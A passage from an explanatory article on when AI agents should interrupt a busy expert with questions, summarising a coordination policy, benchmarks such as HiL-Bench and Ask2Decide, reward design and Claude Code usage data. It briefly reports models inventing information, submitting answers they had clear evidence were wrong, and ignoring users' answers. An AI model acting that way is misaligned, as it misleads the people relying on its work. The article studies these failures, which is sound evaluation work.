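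The expected cost of a larger set of tasks is then roughly the sum of the single-task costs and the added cost of each pair. In each period, the Pairwise Coordination Policy compares plans for who asks, who searches, who works and whose question the person answers. It chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. In the three-task example, it correctly has the lawyer answer B first, because at most two tasks remain after her answer and the policy uses the exact cost of every pair.

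The estimate can miss bottlenecks that involve more than two tasks. Suppose 12 agents each have nine periods of other work, and the person answers one question per period. Any two agents could get their answers in time, so all the pairwise estimates are zero at first, and asking now seems no better than asking later. If every agent waits, the person can't keep up at the end, and the total delay penalty is 163 instead of 114. The policy avoids this by having the person answer a question whenever the estimates are tied.

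Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed and every answer has to come from the person, they prove that its cost is at most twice the optimum. In 180 test cases of this kind, its cost was the lowest possible in 175 and at most 6% higher in the other five. When searches can still succeed and more than two tasks lack information, they have no general guarantee, only a bound that someone would have to check for each set of tasks.

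### Tests of the policy

The main test used 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, which were small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimum and compare several policies with it.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Largest cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same policy without pairwise prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
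| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The pairwise policy cost 18% to 31% less on average than the three simple rules, but only 1.1% less than the version without pairwise prices. So most of the benefit came from weighing search, work and questions properly for each task, and little came from accounting for competition between tasks. The pairwise prices mattered more when search was expensive, because a successful search also frees the person for other agents. They also mattered more as the number of tasks grew, with the average saving from including them rising from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

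In all these tests, interrupting the person cost only 0.1, a fifth of the cost of an answer. For the lawyer, ten minutes of recovery cost two and a half times as much as noticing and answering the question. The percentages therefore apply to someone who loses little by being interrupted.

The researchers also ran a case study with language models. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit it didn't know. It could first pick out the current quotes and calculate the total costs. A search returned six documents, such as drafts, outdated versions and requirements for other purchases. They included the correct limit only if the search succeeded. When asked, a scripted person always gave the right answer. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carried out the agents' steps, while the policy decided when they searched, worked or asked.

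The agents made no mistakes in 640 supplier choices and judged all 367 searches correctly, so differences in cost came entirely from the policies. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy cost the same as always asking, because neither policy searched.

The pairwise prices had their largest effect when the person was available only a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. A search had a 24% chance of success, and success would save a single agent about 4.5. The average saving of 1.08 was less than the cost of the search, so an agent considering only its own task should not search. The pairwise policy still searched 3.6 times per set of four tasks, and it asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0. It cost 11.2% less on average than the version without pairwise prices, although ten sets of tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. The mathematical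 model predicted a saving of 9.4%.

### Applying the model to real experts

The policy requires estimates of how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong estimates on 144 sets of four tasks. Its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case, when the estimate of the person's availability was too low, its cost was 10.3% above the optimum. With this error, the version without pairwise prices did better on average. A company with only a vague idea of its lawyer's schedule might reasonably start with that simpler version.

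In the model, answers and successful searches are also always right, and agents never guess. In practice, the contract agent could guess the cap and risk a $600 redraft, or its search could find an old contract whose cap is no longer company policy. No real expert took part in the case study, so it can't show whether an expert would follow the recommended order, answer less carefully as questions accumulate, or object to questions that agents later withdraw.

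The model also makes the simplifying assumption that the person answers at most one question per period, and that her availability in one period doesn't affect her availability in the next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often check in for a while and answer several questions at once, so questions should be ready when such a session starts, which would favour batching them. If the lawyer reads her agents' questions at noon and at four, an agent can add its question to the list early and keep searching. If it finds the answer before noon, it can remove the question without taking any of her time.

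## Testing whether an agent asks well

A company can test an agent on old contracts with known answers before letting it interrupt the company's lawyer. Suppose the test uses 100 contracts that need a liability cap. The guide to contract terms specifies the cap for 75 of them, and for the other 25 the agent's best guess is right 80% of the time. As before, a wrong cap costs $600 and a question costs $42. The table compares four agents.

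| What the agent does | Right caps | Questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 95 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Asks about every contract | 100 | 100 | $4,200 |
| Asks about the 25 unsettled contracts | 100 | 25 | $1,050 |
| Asks about 25 settled contracts | 95 | 25 | $4,050 |

All four agents get at least 95% of the caps right, but the one that never asks gets 20 of them right by luck. Ranking the agents by how few questions they ask would put that agent first, and would not separate the cheapest agent from one that asks just as often but about the wrong contracts. Luck counts for even more in some benchmarks, where an agent passes a task if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that chose between the two caps by tossing a coin would pass 87.5% of the time.

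A test must measure separately whether an agent notices missing information, asks about the gaps that matter, uses the answers, and avoids unnecessary questions.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests several of these abilities separately in software repair. A language model shortened 500 bug reports from Python projects, removing details such as error messages. Six models then attempted repairs with the full report, with the short one, and with the short one plus a simulated user who had the full version.

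The models rarely asked questions unless their instructions required it. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at telling short reports from full ones, with accuracies of 84% and 89%. When the models had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the results show that an agent can benefit from asking even if it is poor at noticing missing information.

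An agent can also ask a question and then ignore the answer. When users told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it tended to search the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of those problems, compared with 55% when it did not get the file locations. Answering wasted the user's time, and counting questions and answers would not have revealed this.

### Scoring questions for precision and recall

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on both the gaps they miss and the questions they waste. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs and half are database queries. Human annotators gave each task three to five gaps by removing a fact, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. One query, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing fact if the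 question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

Many gaps in a task become visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in a database task when it had only the description, and 61% when it could also open the database.

The score, called Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about):

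Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that never asks scores zero. An agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions scores 14.5%, because its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%.

The four models in the main test passed 75–89% of tasks when their instructions supplied all the missing facts, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for them. The table also includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two newer models from the paper's full results.

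| Model | Tasks passed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

The pass rates make the agents look worse at asking than they are. An agent has to find every gap to pass, so it can find more than half the gaps and still fail most tasks. Database tasks have four gaps on average. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each one, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. It actually passed 39% of the database tasks.

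The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 seldom noticed that anything was missing and carried on confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and did nothing about it. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 of its failures on database tasks, all cases where it pursued the wrong goal or made up information instead of asking. In eight of them, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

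Ask-F1 doesn't include the price of a question. If only the 25 unsettled contracts count as gaps, the four contract agents would score 0%, 40%, 100% and 0%. Asking about everything would therefore score higher than never asking, even though it costs $1,200 more at $42 a question. At $12 a question, it would cost $1,800 less, but the scores would be the same.

The benchmark also counts a question that covers several gaps as resolving at most one. This keeps the gaps separate for scoring, but it penalises an agent that saves the lawyer an interruption by putting two questions in one message.

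### Testing whether agents ask about facts that matter

In HiL-Bench, an agent fails if it leaves any gap unresolved, but real requests also omit details that make no difference. *From Questions to Decisions* uses Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, to test whether agents can tell which missing details matter. The agent receives a request and some records. An "operator" knows facts about that day that the records omit, such as a vehicle that has to be back early. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan, and can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

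A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. An optimisation program then calculates the regret of not knowing a fact:

regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

An agent that doesn't know whether the fact is true can choose the plan whose worse outcome is least bad. The regret is the loss in that outcome. If the same plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

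The value of a question can depend heavily on what the agent has already learned. In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but today the deadline is 10:00. The regret of not knowing this is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that already knows all the other hidden facts. For another hidden fact, a rule that no ride may exceed 25 minutes, the regret instead rises from zero to 0.141.

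Many relevant facts are paired with a similar one that doesn't affect the best plan. For example, vehicle 2's 10:40 return deadline sounds as important as vehicle 1's deadline, but the best plan is the same with or without it. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, while one that works out which constraints affect its plan should ask mainly about vehicle 1.

Regret doesn't account for how likely a fact is. If the contract agent has to choose between the two caps, its regret is the full $600 for a redraft, however confident it is, but at 80% confidence the lawyer's answer is worth only $120. High regret therefore doesn't show that a question is worth $42, though zero regret does show that it is pointless.

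The table gives the results with a simulated operator. A first plan is unusable if nobody could carry it out.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Look-alikes learned | First plans unusable | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
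| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models planned well when they had all the facts, but without them they mostly produced plans that could not work. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the relevant facts, only slightly more than the 32–41% they learned of the irrelevant look-alikes. With 43 tasks, each model's margins of error for the two percentages overlap.

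On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol no longer favored relevant facts over look-alikes. It asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on the small ones, and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes. A bigger question budget would probably not have helped much unless the model had also chosen better questions.

The test is harder than many real conversations because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. Without this rule, an agent could ask for "any other constraints" and hear everything at once. A lawyer would probably answer such a question, though she might forget to mention some constraints. Ask2Decide therefore measures how well agents work out for themselves what to ask, but it can't measure how much they would gain from ending a message with an open question.

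### What simulated users get wrong

For the same paper, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. They were not experts in nursing rosters or vehicle routing, so the researchers gave them notes with the hidden facts and a check of each plan. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user, a language model with the same notes, left it out of 7%.

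In the contract example, a simulated lawyer who sees the wrong cap would usually name the right one. A real lawyer might write "that's not what we agreed" and go back to her lease. The agent then has to ask again, and she has to recover from a second interruption. A test with an ordinary simulated user can leave out that second question and make a wrong guess look easier to correct than it is.

The first plan was unusable more often with the ordinary simulated user (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions), so simulated users did not inflate every score. The final plan was unusable in 6.1% of simulated runs and 7.6% of human sessions, or roughly four of 66 runs and six of 79 sessions. There were too few human sessions to show whether the final plans really differed.

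The researchers used these sessions to build CalOp, a more realistic simulated user that gives shorter replies and withholds the correcting fact after 48% of wrong plans. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ended with the best possible plan on 20 of 24 tasks with CalOp, compared with 17 with the ordinary simulated user, but it ended with four unusable plans instead of three. Each figure comes from a single run per task, so chance could explain the differences. CalOp played the operator in the main results above.

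*Ambig-SWE*, HiL-Bench and *Asking What Matters* all use simulated users who supply a missing fact when the agent asks for it properly. These users reply at once and never get tired or mute the agent. The tests therefore show how much an agent can gain by asking a patient, well-informed person, and it may gain less by asking a busy lawyer.

Scoring the first draft, before anyone reacts to it, avoids part of the problem. In Ask2Decide, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. Someone who saw only the final plans might credit the model with asking for information that the operator had to volunteer.

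### Which gaps to test

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classifies gaps in a task's instructions by how agents perform without the missing information. The researchers removed details from office tasks, software repairs and tasks with online tools, then ran agents several times on each shortened version. They call a gap critical if every attempt fails, divergent if only some succeed, and benign if all succeed. The final set has 285 shortened versions.

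On the tasks with online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 37–42% of cases when a goal, a constraint or an input was missing. When the missing detail was background, such as which team should receive a report, it succeeded in 92%, and letting it ask the user did not raise that rate. There seem to have been only 12 of these background cases, but a company can easily copy the method by deleting one detail at a time from old instructions and seeing which deletions spoil the contract.

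In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues compared the effects of leaving out different parts of an agent's instructions. Their 20,160 runs used five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3), each in four harnesses. With full instructions, agents finished the task without breaking a rule in 76.5% of runs. That fell to 19.4% when context such as the right data source was missing, 12.5% when the goal was missing, and 0% when the constraints were missing.

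Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average result on that task with full instructions. Estimated success rose by 24 points when goals were missing and 10 when context was missing, but only 3 when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them. These estimates are probably too high, since they assume that one question gets the agent all the information it lacked.

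The harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs under a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% under the other three. A company therefore needs to test the combination of model and harness it will use.

### Questions a person can answer

A question about important missing information is useless if the person can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions whose answers appeared in the full report of a software fault with questions whose answers did not. People who report a fault can usually paste an error message or say which version of Python they use, but they are unlikely to know the order in which hidden parts of the program run. Likewise, the lawyer can say which cap she agreed with the supplier, but not which losses the supplier's insurer would refuse to cover.

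The same study hid different combinations of information in 700 versions of fault reports and estimated how much each kind contributed to a successful repair. Error messages contributed most, followed by details of how to make the fix, although the margins of error overlapped. The researchers write that people most often leave out a description of what the program should do. In the text, they report that this was missing from 65% of vague reports and error information from 33%, but their table gives the figures the other way round. If the table is right, people most often leave out error information, the kind that contributed most to repairs.

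Pu and colleagues also measured gain per question, or how much success improved for each question asked. On the tasks with online tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed fewer than half as many questions. Gain per question is a fair way to compare two agents when they gain the same amount.

Gain per question can mislead when some questions are worth more than others, so the company should compare agents by net benefit. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less than five points. In the contract with ten open points, an agent that asks only about the most valuable one gains $400 per question, for a net benefit of $358. An agent that asks about the top five gains only $141 per question, but its net benefit is $495.

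Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent adjusts to a busy person. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The number of questions fell from 266 to 124, while the gain in completed steps fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. Questions fell by about half but the benefit fell by only about a third, so the model seems to have dropped some of the less useful questions. The test did not specify how much a question burdens the user, so it doesn't show whether asking fewer was better overall.

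### Whether training helps

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on a reward derived from Ask-F1. The model earned 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. They trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the number of tasks passed all improved. Models trained on only one kind of task also asked better questions on the other kind, although these gains were smaller.

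This reward encourages questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.55 (0.3 plus a quarter of a point), while a miss loses 0.1. A model that maximises the reward should therefore ask whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. For the lawyer, that could mean five or six useless questions for each useful one. A company could adapt the method to an expert whose time is more valuable by raising the penalty to 0.55, which would move the threshold to 50%.

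*Asking What Matters* describes CLARITI, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). CLARITI only writes the questions, and another model repairs the software. Its training rewarded specific, non-redundant questions that the user could answer and that sought information likely to help with the repair. The table shows the results on 250 vague reports.

| Who wrote the questions | Problems solved | Questions per report |
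|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI effectively tied with GPT-5, solving three more problems, and asked 41% fewer questions. But the simulated user could answer only about 37% of either system's questions. An expert would still have to read nearly two questions per report that she couldn't usefully answer.

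When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, CLARITI solved only 24.4% of the problems. They take this as evidence that unanswerable questions do active harm. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain a 12-point drop in problems solved. Other differences between the two versions probably contributed.

Rewarding a model for asking doesn't always make it ask more. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model already trained on its tasks. The researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for moves that repair a misunderstanding, such as asking for missing information. After another 40 training steps, the model made such moves no more often than a version without the bonus, and did no better on 100 new tasks. The paper suggests that the model earned the bonus too rarely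 to learn from it. But between 25% and 37% of its training runs earned the broader version of the bonus, so the small size of the bonus or the short training may have mattered too.

None of these rewards makes the model ask its best question first, which matters when the lawyer may stop replying at any moment. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) proposes training Qwen3-8B with a simulated user whose patience runs out at an unknown point. The reward depends on how much of the user's intention the model has recovered by then, compared with its other attempts at the same task. The model gets almost no reward for details it could have guessed, and it may get none for a good question it leaves until last.

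### What Claude Code's users show

Records of real work avoid the problem of simulated users, but they don't include right answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As noted earlier, it also asked more often than people interrupted it on complex tasks.

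Asking more questions on hard tasks suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how many questions it asks.

When Claude Code stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). The agent probably should have asked a question before some of those interruptions, but others may concern mistakes that no question would have prevented. The percentages are approximate because Claude sorted the reasons itself.

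A low rate of user interruptions doesn't prove that an agent asks well. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though the experienced users more often let it act without approving each step. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Beginners may interrupt less partly because they approve each step beforehand, and perhaps also because they notice fewer mistakes.

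The user's knowledge also affects how well the work turns out. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, users who seemed to be novices at the task had a success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions. For users at the intermediate level and above, the figure was 28–33%. If a company compares two agents by giving one to its senior lawyers and the other to its trainees, any difference in results may come from the users' expertise rather than the agents.

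### A review procedure

A company can review its agent with a simple log and an occasional test. For each question, the log should contain:

1. the gap, the agent's best guess and its confidence in that guess just before it asked
2. where the agent had already looked
3. when the question reached the lawyer, what she replied and how long she took
4. whether her reply changed the draft

The log should also include every correction the lawyer makes and every fact she volunteers. It still won't include guesses she doesn't notice, so someone should regularly check the agent's choices in a random sample of first drafts against what she wanted.

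| Sign in the log or sample | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Replies about one kind of gap change the draft less often than the break-even error rate | Too many questions |
| The lawyer's replies become careless, or she approves deliberate mistakes | Too many questions |
| The lawyer keeps correcting or volunteering the same kind of fact | Too few questions |
| The agent's working notes contain a serious doubt that it neither asked about nor marked in the draft | Too few questions |
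| The lawyer often replies that she doesn't know or that the answer is in the files | Irrelevant or unnecessary questions |
| The agent asks about look-alikes as often as about facts that matter | Irrelevant questions |
| The lawyer answers, but the draft doesn't reflect her answer | The agent doesn't use answers |

An agent can be asking well even if most replies confirm its guess. At $42 a question, the company should worry only if fewer than 7% of replies about the cap change the draft.

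The company should repeat the test on old contracts whenever it changes the model or the harness. It can remove some facts that affect the draft and an equal number that only look relevant, such as the liability cap for a product that the order doesn't include. A colleague can play the lawyer, keep the replies short, and sometimes say only that a draft is wrong. Removing three facts of each kind from 30 contracts would give 90 relevant facts and 90 look-alikes. Even with that many, the agent would have to ask about relevant facts more often than look-alikes by over roughly 14 percentage points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The models in Ask2Decide showed a difference of only five to 11 points.
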